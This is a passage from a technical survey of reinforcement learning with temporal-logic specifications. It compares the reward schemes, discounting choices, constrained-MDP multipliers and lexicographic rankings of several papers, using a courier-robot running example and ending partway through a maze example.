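In *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018) designed their reward for automata with several sets of accepting states, each of which the run must keep revisiting forever. The tour of red, yellow and green regions is such a task. If every visit to any region earned a reward, the agent could keep earning rewards by staying in the red one. Their method therefore keeps a list of the sets that the agent has yet to visit. Visiting a listed set earns a reward and removes that set from the list. The list refills only once the agent has visited them all, so an agent that never goes to green soon stops earning rewards.

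They compared this method with the Rabin method of Sadigh and colleagues on a 5-by-5 grid, where a robot had to keep visiting two areas and avoid a third. Their product MDP had 75 states, compared with 150 for the Rabin method, and they obtained the same trajectories after 50 iterations instead of 600. This is a single small example, but the product MDP has fewer states because the automaton is smaller.

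In a later version, Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, also let the labels vary at random, so a cell may or may not contain a person or a target. On a grid of 100 cells, a robot had to keep photographing one target and visiting a user, visit another target at least once, and avoid obstacles. When its movements were reliable, it took 260,000 episodes, or about half an hour, to learn a policy that satisfied the task with probability 1.

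When one action in five went wrong, every policy had a satisfaction probability of zero, because the robot was certain to hit an obstacle eventually. Policies still earned different list rewards, because the robot collected rewards until its first collision. Like robustness, the list reward gives partial credit, so it isn't identical to satisfaction probability.

### How discounting brings back a faulty score

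Both papers claim that the policy with the highest discounted reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. The proofs treat the discounted reward as a fixed multiple of the satisfaction probability, but the multiple depends on how soon the agent earns its rewards. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and has two routes. The fast route takes 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, while the slow route takes 50 steps and always succeeds. If the discounting is strong enough, the fast route has the higher expected discounted reward even though it is less likely to succeed.

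| Discount factor | Fast route | Slow route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.005 | Fast |
| 0.99 | 0.856 | 0.605 | Fast |
| 0.995 | 0.878 | 0.778 | Fast |
| 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.951 | Slow |

The entries are 0.9γ⁵ and γ⁵⁰. The slow route has the higher value only if γ⁴⁵ is greater than 0.9, which requires a discount factor above about 0.9977. Below that, the agent accepts a 10% failure rate to save 45 steps, although the formula contains no deadline. This is proxy exploitation again, but the error now comes from the learning algorithm's settings instead of the robustness degree. With a discount factor of 0.99, the courier would likewise abandon the railed route for the open one if the railed route took ten steps longer.

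The right discount factor depends on the transition probabilities that the agent is supposed to learn, so a designer can't simply look it up. The 2018 experiments used 0.9, even on grids of 40 by 40 cells. Hasanbeig and colleagues found that their satisfaction probabilities agreed with a model checker's, but those probabilities came from a separate calculation of the best possible value. The agreement therefore confirms that calculation but doesn't show whether the learned policies reached the best value.

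With a discount factor of 1, the agent no longer loses reward by being slow, but it still gains by collecting rewards more often. In 2019, Hasanbeig and colleagues replied to Hahn and colleagues' objection about frequency with an example like the safe and risky branches above. They conceded that in some cases no discount factor below 1 gives the right choice, but argued that their method still works because it learns in episodes, which permits a factor of exactly 1. But they compared the first n rewards on each branch, and the safe branch takes three times as many steps to produce them. In episodes of equal length, the risky branch still earns more whenever its chance of success is above one third.

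### Discounting only when a reward arrives

A better approach is to discount mainly at the steps where the agent receives a reward. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) uses a discount factor of 1 − r at a step with reward r, and a factor γ close to 1 at all other steps. If every accepting visit gives a reward of 0.1, the first adds 0.1 to the return, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081, ignoring the small loss from γ. If γ is exactly 1, the return equals the probability of ending the run in Hahn and colleagues' scheme with 1 − ζ = 0.1, and infinitely many visits add up to 1, however far apart they are.

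Shao and Kwiatkowska make two changes to speed up learning. One is a counter in the product MDP that records how many accepting states the agent has visited, up to a limit K. In the experiments, the reward grows in proportion to the counter, so a few easy visits at the start of a dead end bring little reward. The agent doesn't have to learn separate values for each count, because the best action doesn't depend on the counter.

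The other change, counterfactual updating, lets the agent learn about every monitor state from a single step. The robot's movement between cells doesn't depend on the monitor's state, and the designer knows how the monitor responds to each label, so the agent can work out what would have happened from each monitor state and update all those estimates. For example, a courier that crosses a corridor before fetching the coffee also learns about crossing it with the coffee.

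They prove that suitable values of γ and the maximum reward U always exist, and they suggest how to choose them:

U = 1/C and γ = 1 − 1/(C × N + D)

C is the expected number of accepting visits before a run settles into failure, D is the expected number of non-accepting states before it settles into success, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits after that. If C and D are at most 10 and N is 1, this gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

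The paper presents these formulas informally, and they can set γ too low if taken literally. For the fast and slow routes, D is about 50 and the other two terms contribute almost nothing, so γ is about 0.98, well below the required 0.9977. The formulas omit the gap between the best policy and the next best, which Hahn and colleagues' bound includes. A more cautious designer can replace C and D with the number of states divided by the smallest transition probability, and N with the number of states. On an icy lake of 64 cells, where the robot moves in the intended direction only a third of the time, this gives U ≈ 0.005 and γ ≈ 0.99992.

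Shao and Kwiatkowska experimented with much less extreme values, U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. They computed each policy's exact satisfaction probability with a model checker, so they would have detected a policy that earned a high return without satisfying the formula. On the icy lake, where the task was to keep visiting one of two camps without falling into a hole, the versions of their method with counterfactual updates converged to the optimal policy after about 150,000 steps. Three earlier methods, including those of Hahn and colleagues and Hasanbeig and colleagues, had barely begun to converge after 1,200,000 steps.

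The extra updates lengthened the run but sped up convergence. In a larger office task, 6 million steps took 170.9 seconds with the counter alone and 236.1 seconds with both changes, but the time until convergence fell from 96.8 to 27.5 seconds. The settings still mattered, because in a smaller task the method failed to find the optimal policy with γ = 0.9 or with U = 0.5. The more cautious values γ = 0.995 and U = 0.01 did no harm.

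### Replacing the discounted sum with an average

All these methods depend on a parameter that the designer can't set with certainty. One way to avoid this is to maximise the average reward per step over an infinite run. If the robot earns 1 at every step after reaching the goal, a delay of 45 steps doesn't affect the long-run average. The fast route scores 0.9 and the slow route scores 1.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) turns this idea into a general translation. The ω-regular objectives are those that Büchi automata can express, including every LTL formula. The goal is a reward that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities and ensures that every policy that maximises the average reward also maximises the probability of satisfaction. Earlier work had shown that no such translation exists for discounted rewards.

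A reward based only on the current move isn't enough when the agent maximises a long-run average either. In the paper's example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then drives elsewhere forever has the same long-run average as one that never visits, because a single visit doesn't affect an infinite average. The reward must therefore come from a reward machine, which can record whether the car has visited.

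If the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are, the construction selects small accepting end components and fixes one action for each of their states. An agent that follows these actions keeps visiting every state of the component forever and receives a reward of 1 per step, while an agent that deviates receives nothing from then on. Rewarding the agent just for being inside an accepting end component wouldn't be safe, because the component may contain loops that never take an accepting transition.

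If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also records every transition the agent has made and selects new components as the record grows. An agent that has lost its reward by deviating can regain it by discovering a new transition. A component may look closed only because the agent hasn't yet seen one of its exits, but if the agent keeps repeating the same actions, it will eventually find every exit with probability 1.

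The proof shows that no policy's average reward exceeds its satisfaction probability, and that for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first one's satisfaction probability. The highest possible values of the two are therefore equal. A policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best also has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the best, so the agent can't score well by exploiting a difference between the reward and the formula. None of the discounted rewards guarantees this without a well-chosen parameter.

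The machine can become large because it needs a separate state for every set of transitions that the agent may have recorded. Twenty possible transitions give about a million sets. If the designer can list the possible transitions in advance, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

The paper also answers an open question about what is learnable by proving that an agent can learn an optimal policy in the limit. The algorithm solves a series of discounted problems, using a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k² in round k. These failure probabilities sum to at most about 1.64, so the expected number of failed rounds is finite. With probability 1, there is a round after which every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. The agent never learns which round that is, so the theorem doesn't give a designer a stopping rule. No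 algorithm can give a PAC guarantee for infinite-horizon formulas in general.

### Learning without restarts

Average rewards also suit robots that can't be returned to a starting position after each attempt. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) develops a method that learns from one uninterrupted run. Its algorithm, differential Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of the average reward per step and evaluates each action by whether it leads to more or less reward than that average. It needs no discount factor, whereas discounted algorithms become slow and unstable as the factor approaches 1.

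The algorithm is guaranteed to converge only if the agent can get from any state to any other. Adding a monitor can break this condition even if the environment meets it. In the patrol example, the robot can drive out of the wet zone, but the monitor can never leave "trap". Kazemi and colleagues therefore allow only formulas that no finite stretch of behaviour can violate, which they call absolute liveness properties, and construct reward machines that can always return to earlier states. G F *depot* qualifies because a robot that has stayed away from the depot for a year can still satisfy it. In an environment where every state remains reachable, the highest probability of satisfying such a formula is either 0 or 1.

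Kazemi and colleagues report that their method reliably converges to optimal policies in uninterrupted learning, including in cases where earlier methods fail because the product MDP they use contains traps. With restarts, its training time is competitive with that of the earlier methods. Kazemi and colleagues also extend their method to maximise a task reward among the policies that satisfy the formula.

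The restriction to absolute liveness properties excludes safety formulas such as G ¬*wet*. Putting F in front of any formula φ turns it into an absolute liveness property, but this can change the task considerably. F G ¬*wet* only requires the courier robot to eventually stay out of the wet zone for good, so the robot could soak a hundred parcels first and still satisfy the formula with probability 1.

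## What changes when satisfaction is a constraint with a threshold?

When the courier maximises the probability of satisfaction, it gives up 6 units of task reward to avoid nine failures per hundred runs. A designer who can tolerate five failures per hundred could set that as the limit and let the agent maximise task reward within it.

A constrained MDP expresses this kind of goal. The agent maximises reward among the policies that keep a second quantity within a threshold. If the second quantity is the satisfaction probability, the problem is:

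maximise R(π) subject to P(φ) ≥ p

Here π ranges over all policies, including those that choose at random. If the courier's designer sets p at 0.95, the open route fails because its satisfaction probability is only 0.90. The railed and middle routes both pass, and the middle route has the higher task reward, 5. But the courier can earn more than 5 by choosing its route at random.

### Why the best policy is a random draw

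Suppose the courier takes the open route with probability x and the railed route otherwise. Its satisfaction probability is 0.99 − 0.09x and its task reward is 4 + 6x. The threshold limits x to at most 4/9, and at x = 4/9 the task reward is 6.67. Mixing the open route with the middle one gives only 5.83.

If x were smaller, the satisfaction probability would exceed 0.95, and the courier could still earn more by taking the open route more often. The optimal policy therefore has a satisfaction probability of exactly 0.95, unless the policy with the highest task reward already reaches 0.95. A designer who sets this threshold should expect five failures per hundred runs, even though the courier could fail only once.

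The threshold also applies only to the average over the random draw. Eight in nine failures happen on the open route, where a parcel still has a 10% chance of getting wet or arriving late. If every parcel needs at least a 95% chance of arriving dry and on time, the designer has to rule out the draw, and the middle route becomes the best choice.

An ordinary MDP with a fixed number of steps always has a deterministic optimal policy. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a constrained MDP may not. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which gives the probability that the agent is in each state and takes each action at each step. Reward and satisfaction probability are both linear in these numbers, so linear programming can find the best policy if the transition probabilities are known.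 With a single threshold, some mix of two deterministic policies is always optimal.

The reward can be the probability of satisfying another formula. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) uses a linear program to maximise one satisfaction probability while keeping another above a threshold τ. Its formulas are co-safe, which means a finite run can be enough to show that they are satisfied. The agent follows the program's mix of actions until it satisfies one formula, then switches to the policy most likely to satisfy the other.

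### Why a fixed penalty can't replace the threshold

A simpler approach is to add λ × P(φ) to the task reward, with a weight λ that the designer chooses in advance. This is the same as charging a penalty of λ for each failed run. The courier's routes then score as follows:

| λ | Railed | Middle | Open | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 10 | Open |
| 50 | 53.5 | 53 | 55 | Open |
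| 66.7 | 70 | 69 | 70 | Railed or open |
| 100 | 103 | 101 | 100 | Railed |

The open route scores highest when λ is below about 66.7, and the railed route scores highest above that. The middle route never scores highest. If the courier took the open route a third of the time and the railed route otherwise, it would match the middle route's satisfaction probability of 0.96 and earn 6 instead of 5. This mix therefore scores higher than the middle route at every λ, and the better of its two routes scores at least as well as the mix.

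A fixed penalty therefore leads to a failure rate of either 10% or 1%. At the penalty where the agent switches routes, every mix of the two routes scores the same, so the agent has no reason to choose the mix that meets the threshold.

The right penalty also depends on the size of the task reward. If the reward for the open route rose from 10 to 20, the switching point would move to about 178, and a courier with a penalty of 100 would switch to the open route. Under the constraint, it would still take the open route only four times in nine. With a fixed penalty, a large enough task reward can make any number of failures worthwhile, but under a constraint it can't push the optimal policy's failure rate above the threshold.

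### How the multiplier finds the weight

Most learning methods for constrained MDPs use a Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight λ that the algorithm adjusts during learning. The combined objective is:

L(π, λ) = R(π) + λ(P(φ) − p)

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current λ, and then updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(p − P(φ)))

The multiplier λ rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while the policy more than meets it, and the step size η controls how quickly λ changes. Since λp doesn't depend on the policy, the learner still maximises a weighted sum at every step. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that for each fixed λ, the inner problem is an ordinary unconstrained MDP. The designer now chooses p, and the algorithm searches for the weight λ.

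On the courier's floor, this search for λ never converges. Suppose η is 100 and the agent finds the best route for the current λ in every round. When the agent takes the open route, it misses the threshold by 0.05, so λ rises by 5. When it takes the railed route, it exceeds the threshold by 0.04, so λ falls by 4.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
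| λ | 70 | 66 | 71 | 67 | 63 | 68 | 64 | 69 | 65 |
| Route | Railed | Open | Railed | Railed | Open | Railed | Open | Railed | Open |

By round 10, four rises of 5 have cancelled five falls of 4, so λ is back at 70 and the cycle repeats. The courier takes the open route in four rounds out of nine, which is the optimal mix. The average of the nine policies therefore solves the problem, although no single one does. An engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either 10% failures or a task reward of 4. A smaller η makes λ swing less, but the route still jumps whenever λ crosses 66.7.

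For this reason, these methods generally need to average over the rounds to converge. Averaging is awkward when each policy is a large neural network, so some researchers try to make the last policy converge instead. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), a standard method oscillated, and as a result its last policy violated the constraint. A regularised version damped the oscillation, and an "optimistic" version, which extrapolates from recent updates, almost removed it. An existing method that adjusts the multiplier with a rule from control engineering also avoided oscillation, but its policy was far from optimal.

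Oscillation depends on the threshold. *ReLOAD* (2023) observes that extreme thresholds rarely cause it in practice, because one of the two objectives then dominates and the problem is nearly an ordinary MDP. With a threshold of 0.90 or less, the courier's multiplier falls to zero and the agent settles on the open route. With a threshold of 0.99, the multiplier rises until the agent chooses the railed route, then stops changing. With a threshold of 0.995, which no route can meet, the multiplier rises indefinitely and the agent eventually maximises the probability of satisfaction.

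### Expected cost, satisfaction probability and every run

General algorithms for constrained MDPs limit an expected total cost. If each failed run incurs a cost of 1, the expected cost is the probability of failure, so a limit on it sets a threshold on the probability of satisfaction. Many methods instead assign a cost to every step that breaks a rule, which limits the expected number of those steps. Suppose one policy spends a single step in the wet zone in 20% of its runs, and another spends twenty steps there in 1% of its runs. Both have an expected cost of 0.2, but their satisfaction probabilities are 0.80 and 0.99.

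A small limit on the expected number of violations still gives some protection, because the probability of at least one violation can't exceed that number, but a limit above 1 gives none. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used a limit of 25 on the expected cost per episode in simulated robot tasks, so a policy could meet it and still break the rule in every run. Discounting weakens the limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than 1% of what it would at the start.

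The strictest constraints require every possible run to satisfy the formula, even runs with probability 0. *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) distinguishes this sure satisfaction from almost-sure satisfaction, which only requires the formula to hold with probability 1. The agent knows which transitions are possible and a lower bound on their probabilities. It has to satisfy the formula while it learns to maximise its average reward per step.

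One example from Křetínský and colleagues has two actions. Repeating action *a* forever takes the agent to a required state infinitely often with probability 1, but action *b* may give more reward. The agent first tries each action n times to estimate its reward. If *b* looks better, the agent then takes *b* for K steps and *a* once, repeating this pattern forever. It still reaches the required state infinitely often, and if K is large, the occasional *a* barely lowers the average reward. For environments where the agent can always move between all states, they prove that a policy with finite memory can satisfy such a formula with probability 1 and, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, come as close as desired to the best average reward. To satisfy the formula on every possible run, where that is possible, the policy may need infinite memory.

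| What the constraint limits | Promise after convergence | Promise during training |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average cost is within the limit, but single runs can exceed it | None if a multiplier enforces it |
| Satisfaction probability | On average, at least a fraction p of runs satisfy the formula | None if a multiplier enforces it |
| Every run | All runs satisfy the formula, or all but a set of probability zero | The same promise, because learning is part of the run |

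A multiplier rises only after the agent has violated the constraint, so it can't prevent early violations. Methods that meet a probability threshold from the first episode do so by restricting the agent's actions, which requires prior knowledge. A constraint that must hold on every run can also be impossible to meet. It is for the courier, because even the railed route fails once in a hundred runs.

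### A probability threshold for STL

Kalagarla and colleagues designed a learning method that constrains the satisfaction probability itself. Their STL formulas have at most two layers of temporal operators and a fixed horizon. The agent keeps a counter for each inner part of the formula, whereas Aksaray and colleagues store the last τ states. For "visit A within the next 2 steps", the counter is set to 3 whenever the robot is in A and otherwise drops by one, and the condition fails if it reaches zero. A flag records whether the outer formula has held so far. The agent receives a score of 1 at the last step if the flag shows success, so its expected score equals the satisfaction probability. For a patrol task on 16 cells, this gives 768 states, while storing the last three cells would take up to 4,096.

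The algorithm treats learning as a game between two players. In each round, one player runs Q-learning to find the best policy for the current weighted sum, then simulates 5,000 runs to estimate how often that policy takes each action. The other player updates the multiplier. At the end, the algorithm averages the estimates from all rounds and turns them into a single randomized policy, which is the averaging needed in the courier example.

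In the experiments, a robot moved in the intended direction 93% of the time, and each move had a cost. The first task was to reach a corner of a 36-cell grid and stay there for one time unit. Kalagarla and colleagues used the true transition probabilities to compute the lowest possible cost, and tested each learned policy on 10,000 runs.

| Task | Threshold | Measured satisfaction | Cost of learned policy | Lowest possible cost |
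|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach and stay | 0.5 | 0.501 | 6.284 | 5.881 |
| Reach and stay | 0.9 | 0.897 | 7.589 | 7.494 |
| Patrol two cells | 0.7 | 0.702 | 17.215 | 16.875 |

All three policies were almost exactly at their thresholds, and costs were at most 7% above the minimum. The value of 0.897 is within sampling error of 0.9 for 10,000 runs, so it doesn't show a real violation. But the method guarantees the threshold only within a tolerance, which shrinks with more rounds, better estimates and a higher cap on the multiplier. A designer who needs at least 0.9 should therefore set the threshold slightly higher.

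### Multipliers in deep reinforcement learning

Tables of states don't work for robots with continuous positions and speeds, so researchers have combined multipliers with neural networks. They have usually replaced the satisfaction probability with something easier to estimate.

Ikemoto and Ushio (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation*, start from the requirement that each run satisfies an STL formula, but constrain the expected discounted sum of a per-step reward. They use the true-or-false version of Aksaray and colleagues' exponential reward, so for an "always" formula the constraint roughly limits the expected number of steps where the required condition fails. The threshold doesn't translate directly into a satisfaction probability, and Ikemoto and Ushio treat it as a tuning parameter that makes the agent more or less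 cautious.

Ikemoto and Ushio train two networks, one to estimate future task reward and the other to estimate future formula reward. The policy maximises the first estimate plus the multiplier times the second. Early in training, an agent may pursue the task reward and rarely satisfy the formula, leaving it few successes to learn from. They therefore train the agent on the formula reward alone at first and add the task reward later. They warn that the switch can make learning unstable for a while.

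Quint and colleagues tested whether a learner with a multiplier does better if it can see the monitor's state. They trained agents on twelve simulated robot tasks with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. Agents that could see the monitor's state had fewer violations in nine of the twelve. When a wheeled robot had to push a box, for example, violations fell from 39% to 3% of an unconstrained agent's level, while the task reward fell from 88% to 74%. In three other tasks with the wheeled robot, neither kind of agent earned more than about 3% of the unconstrained reward. Quint and colleagues warn that a large penalty for rare violations can make an agent needlessly cautious early in training, which may have happened in these tasks.

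*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a weighted cost each time a monitor detects a violation, and uses a separate multiplier for each rule. In a driving simulator, the stricter version, with a cost limit of 0.02, had a collision rate of 0.143, against 0.262 for PPO without constraints. Each figure comes from three training runs and has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the difference could be due to chance. The stricter version also finished with an average cost of 0.25 per episode, more than ten times its limit, and its multiplier had risen only to 0.03. The looser version met its limit of 0.1, but its multiplier was 0.00 after rounding, so by the end it was training almost entirely on the task reward.

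The convergence theorem doesn't show whether the constraint will hold, because it bounds the average distance from a point where neither the policy nor the multiplier would change. The bound for the multiplier also includes the largest violation possible under any policy, and this term doesn't shrink with more training.

### When the learner ignores the formula

Shah and colleagues use the highest attainable satisfaction probability as the threshold. A policy can't exceed this threshold, so the multiplier never needs to fall, and they replace it with a fixed λ. They prove that if λ is large enough, the policy with the best weighted sum also has the highest formula score. It is large enough if it exceeds the widest possible difference in task reward divided by the gap in formula score between the best policies and the next best. For the courier's three routes, this bound is 6 / 0.03 = 200.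 Any λ above 66.7 would work for these routes, but the theorem also has to cover less favourable cases. The gap is usually unknown, so in practice they tune λ.

A suitable weight helps only if the learner encounters the reward it multiplies. As the world of coloured regions showed, deep learners often ignore a formula that gives a reward only after a complete tour. Shah and colleagues' remedy, cycle experience replay (CyclER), rewards parts of the tour. The algorithm first lists every route through the monitor that leads to acceptance without needless loops. After each episode, it checks how far the agent got along each route and rewards progress along the best one. If the agent has visited red and then green, the route red–green–yellow gives two rewards of 1/3. A route that requires being in yellow and green at the same time would give only 1/2, for reaching red. The agent gets the reward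 for each part only once until it completes the tour, so going back and forth between red and green adds no reward.

The table compares CyclER with an earlier method that rewards only completed tours. In each cell, the first number is the average number of completed tours per run and the second is the task reward.

| Training reward | Coloured regions | Zones with hazards | Buttons with moving obstacles |
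|---|---|---|---|
| CyclER and task reward | 2.0 / 45.3 | 1.8 / −27.8 | 2.6 / 30.4 |
| Completed tours and task reward | 0.0 / 103.4 | 0.0 / −3.8 | 0.0 / 118.8 |
| Completed tours only | 0.8 / 30.8 | 0.0 / −2.7 | 0.6 / 13.2 |

Without CyclER, agents that received a task reward never completed a tour. Removing the task reward helped only a little, so distraction by that reward was only part of the problem. Shah and colleagues also trained agents on two robustness-based rewards in the last two environments. These agents learned to raise their robustness scores but never completed a tour, another case of proxy exploitation.

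In the coloured regions, CyclER agents with λ = 100 completed no tours and earned a task reward of 62.7. With λ = 300, they completed 2.0 tours and earned 37.2, and raising λ to 400 changed little. The change between λ = 100 and λ = 300 resembles the courier's sudden switch between routes.

CyclER brings partial credit back into the objective, so an agent that never completes a tour can still earn part of the reward once. According to Shah and colleagues' theorem, the policy that maximises the shaped reward still has close to the highest satisfaction probability, under the same kind of gap assumption. The experiments count completed tours instead of measuring that probability. An average of 2.0 tours could come from half the runs completing four tours and the other half completing none.

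### Filtering actions with a learned safety estimate

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) does not use the multiplier. It uses the monitor to separate what the robot must avoid at each stage from what it must reach next. For every action, the agent learns to estimate the future reward and the lowest safety margin during the rest of the run. It then takes the action with the highest reward estimate among those whose safety estimate is above a limit, normally zero. This works like a shield that the agent has to learn, so it offers no protection until the safety estimates are accurate.

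ACQL deals with rare rewards by using hindsight experience replay, which treats the place a robot reached in a failed attempt as if it had been the goal. Manganaris and colleagues tested the method on a simulated point robot, quadcopter and four-legged robot, with five training runs for each task. When the task was to reach a goal and avoid a forbidden region, the three robots succeeded in 100%, 95% and 85% of test episodes. With the better of two earlier methods, they succeeded in 4%, 15% and 9%. For tasks with two goals and nothing to avoid, one of the earlier methods did about as well as ACQL.

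Both parts of the design mattered. Without hindsight replay, average success fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. On tasks with something to avoid, replacing the lowest margin with a discounted sum of costs reduced success from 75.4% to 4.6%. That version still filtered actions, so the result doesn't show how well a multiplier would have worked.

Training was not always reliable. When the point robot had to avoid a region only until it reached its first goal, average success across five training runs was 60%, with a standard deviation of 54.8 points. This is consistent with three runs that always succeeded and two that always failed. Manganaris and colleagues prove that ACQL converges to an optimal policy as training continues indefinitely, but only for finite MDPs. Their robots have continuous states, so the proof does not cover them.

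They also state that the final policy never violates the safety part of the formula whenever this is possible. This doesn't follow in a random environment, because the constraint applies to the expected lowest margin. If the courier's robustness values are clearances from the wet zone, all three routes have an expected lowest margin above zero, so the agent may take any of them. It picks the open route for its task reward, and would still do so if there were a perfectly safe fourth route with a reward of 3.

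Replacing each margin with its sign, +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe, would turn the limit into a probability threshold. The expected lowest sign in a run would then be 2P − 1, where P is the probability that the whole run stays safe. A limit of zero would require only that P is above one half, and a threshold of 0.95 on P would need a limit of 0.9.

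## What changes when satisfaction is ranked above the task reward?

To set a threshold, a designer has to guess what the environment allows. No route on the courier's floor reaches a satisfaction probability of 0.995, and a threshold of 0.90 lets the courier fail once in ten runs even though it could fail only once in a hundred. A lexicographic objective avoids this guess by comparing each policy with the highest satisfaction probability attainable.

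For a formula ranked above a task reward, the successive filtering that Skalse, Hammond and colleagues use in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* amounts to:

maximise R(π) subject to P(φ) ≥ P* − ε

P* is the highest satisfaction probability that any policy attains, and ε is the slack. P* is 0.99 for the courier.

| Slack ε | Lowest satisfaction allowed | Best single route | Best random draw |
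|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | Railed, reward 4 | Railed only, reward 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | Railed, reward 4 | Open 1/9 of the time, reward 4.67 |
| 0.03 | 0.96 | Middle, reward 5 | Open 1/3 of the time, reward 6 |
| 0.09 | 0.90 | Open, reward 10 | Open only, reward 10 |

The first filter ignores the task reward, so no amount of reward can make up for a loss of satisfaction beyond the slack. The same is true of a threshold. If the designer already knows P*, a slack of 0.04 is the same as a threshold of 0.95. The two differ when P* is unknown or changes. Suppose the rails wear out and the best route now succeeds only 94% of the time. No policy meets the threshold of 0.95 any more, but the ranking still has a solution, because the policy with the highest satisfaction probability always passes the first filter. The weakness is that the ranking would also accept a best attainable probability of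 0.40 without any sign of trouble, whereas with a threshold set above that, the designer would find out that no policy meets it.

### Why the reward rarely gets a say

Without slack, the task reward only affects the choice between policies with exactly the same satisfaction probability. The courier's three routes all have different probabilities, so under a strict ranking the courier takes the railed route, as it would with no task reward.

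Policies can tie on satisfaction probability. In a deterministic environment, many policies may satisfy a formula with certainty. Policies also tie once the outcome of a run is settled. After the courier enters the wet zone, every action has a satisfaction probability of zero, so only the task reward affects the courier's choices for the rest of the run, even if they take it through more water. Ties are rare in a random environment with a deadline, because almost any change of policy alters the satisfaction probability a little.

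A learner also has to work with estimates. Two routes that truly tie will almost never have equal estimates, so the choice between them depends on noise instead of the reward. Detecting a small real difference takes many runs. For the gap between 0.99 and 0.96 to be twice its standard error, the courier needs about 215 runs on each route. For a gap between 0.990 and 0.989, it needs about 83,000.

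Slack lets the reward count despite small differences in satisfaction and noisy estimates, but it brings back the trade-off between satisfaction and reward. It limits how much satisfaction the agent can give up, but within that limit the agent gives it up for any gain in reward, however small. If the middle route earned 4.01 instead of 5, a courier restricted to single routes with a slack of 0.03 would still choose it over the railed route, accepting three more failures per hundred runs for 0.01 of reward.

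### Filtering one action at a time

Skalse and colleagues turn the ranking into a form of Q-learning. The agent learns a separate value estimate for each objective. In each state, it keeps the actions whose estimate for the first objective is within a tolerance τ of the best, and among these it looks for the best on the second objective. When it updates its estimate for the second objective, it assumes that its next action will also meet this tolerance.

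They prove that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under several conditions. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and the rewards must be bounded. The agent must either discount future rewards or be certain to reach a terminal state. It must also try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace.

The last condition is that τ must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions in a state. Read literally, this rules out exact ties, since a tie makes the smallest difference zero. But a strict ranking uses the second objective only when actions tie on the first. The condition makes more sense if it refers to the smallest nonzero difference, though the designer can't know this number in advance. The designer could lower τ gradually during training, but if τ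 shrinks faster than the value estimates settle, the agent may exclude an action that truly ties with the best.

For larger tolerances, they prove only that the policy's long-run value on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ) below the best. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the possible loss is 100 times the tolerance, so a designer who wants to lose no more than 0.03 has to set τ at 0.0003 or lower. The same bound holds for the second objective but is not guaranteed for a third.

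The loss can be this large because the filter applies to each decision separately. Suppose the courier reaches ten junctions, each with a shortcut that lowers its chance of success by 0.03. With a tolerance of 0.03, the filter allows every shortcut, and a courier that takes all ten lowers its chance of success by 0.30. A slack of 0.03 allows a loss of only 0.03 for the whole policy, so the algorithm's per-decision tolerance is not the same as the designer's slack.

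### Why Bellman's equation fails

Q-learning relies on Bellman's equation, which defines an action's value as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. This requires that the best action in a state doesn't depend on what the agent did before. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) explains that rankings with thresholds violate this requirement.

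In a thresholded ranking, all values above the threshold count as equal. If no policy reaches the threshold, the agent gets as close to it as it can, so the threshold works as a constraint with a fallback.

Suppose the first objective is to use at most 10 units of battery. A robot that reaches a cell having used 2 units can take a detour, while one that reaches the same cell having used 9 may have to go straight to the depot. A value estimate covers only future consumption, so it is the same for both robots. Adding the consumption so far to the state would help, just as a monitor adds the formula's progress to it. But a monitor doesn't record how much satisfaction the policy has given up at other junctions, so it doesn't solve the problem of the ten shortcuts.

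Slack applied to each action has a similar problem. Tercan and Prabhu show this with a small maze in which a penalty tile lies between the start and the goal. Reaching the goal is the first objective and avoiding penalties is the second. The direct path takes two moves, and a detour around the tile takes four. The agent receives a reward R only when it reaches the goal, discounted by γ for every move after the first.

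- To permit the detour, the slack must be at least γR − γ³R.
- To stop the agent from wasting a move when it is next to the goal, the slack must be below R − γR.

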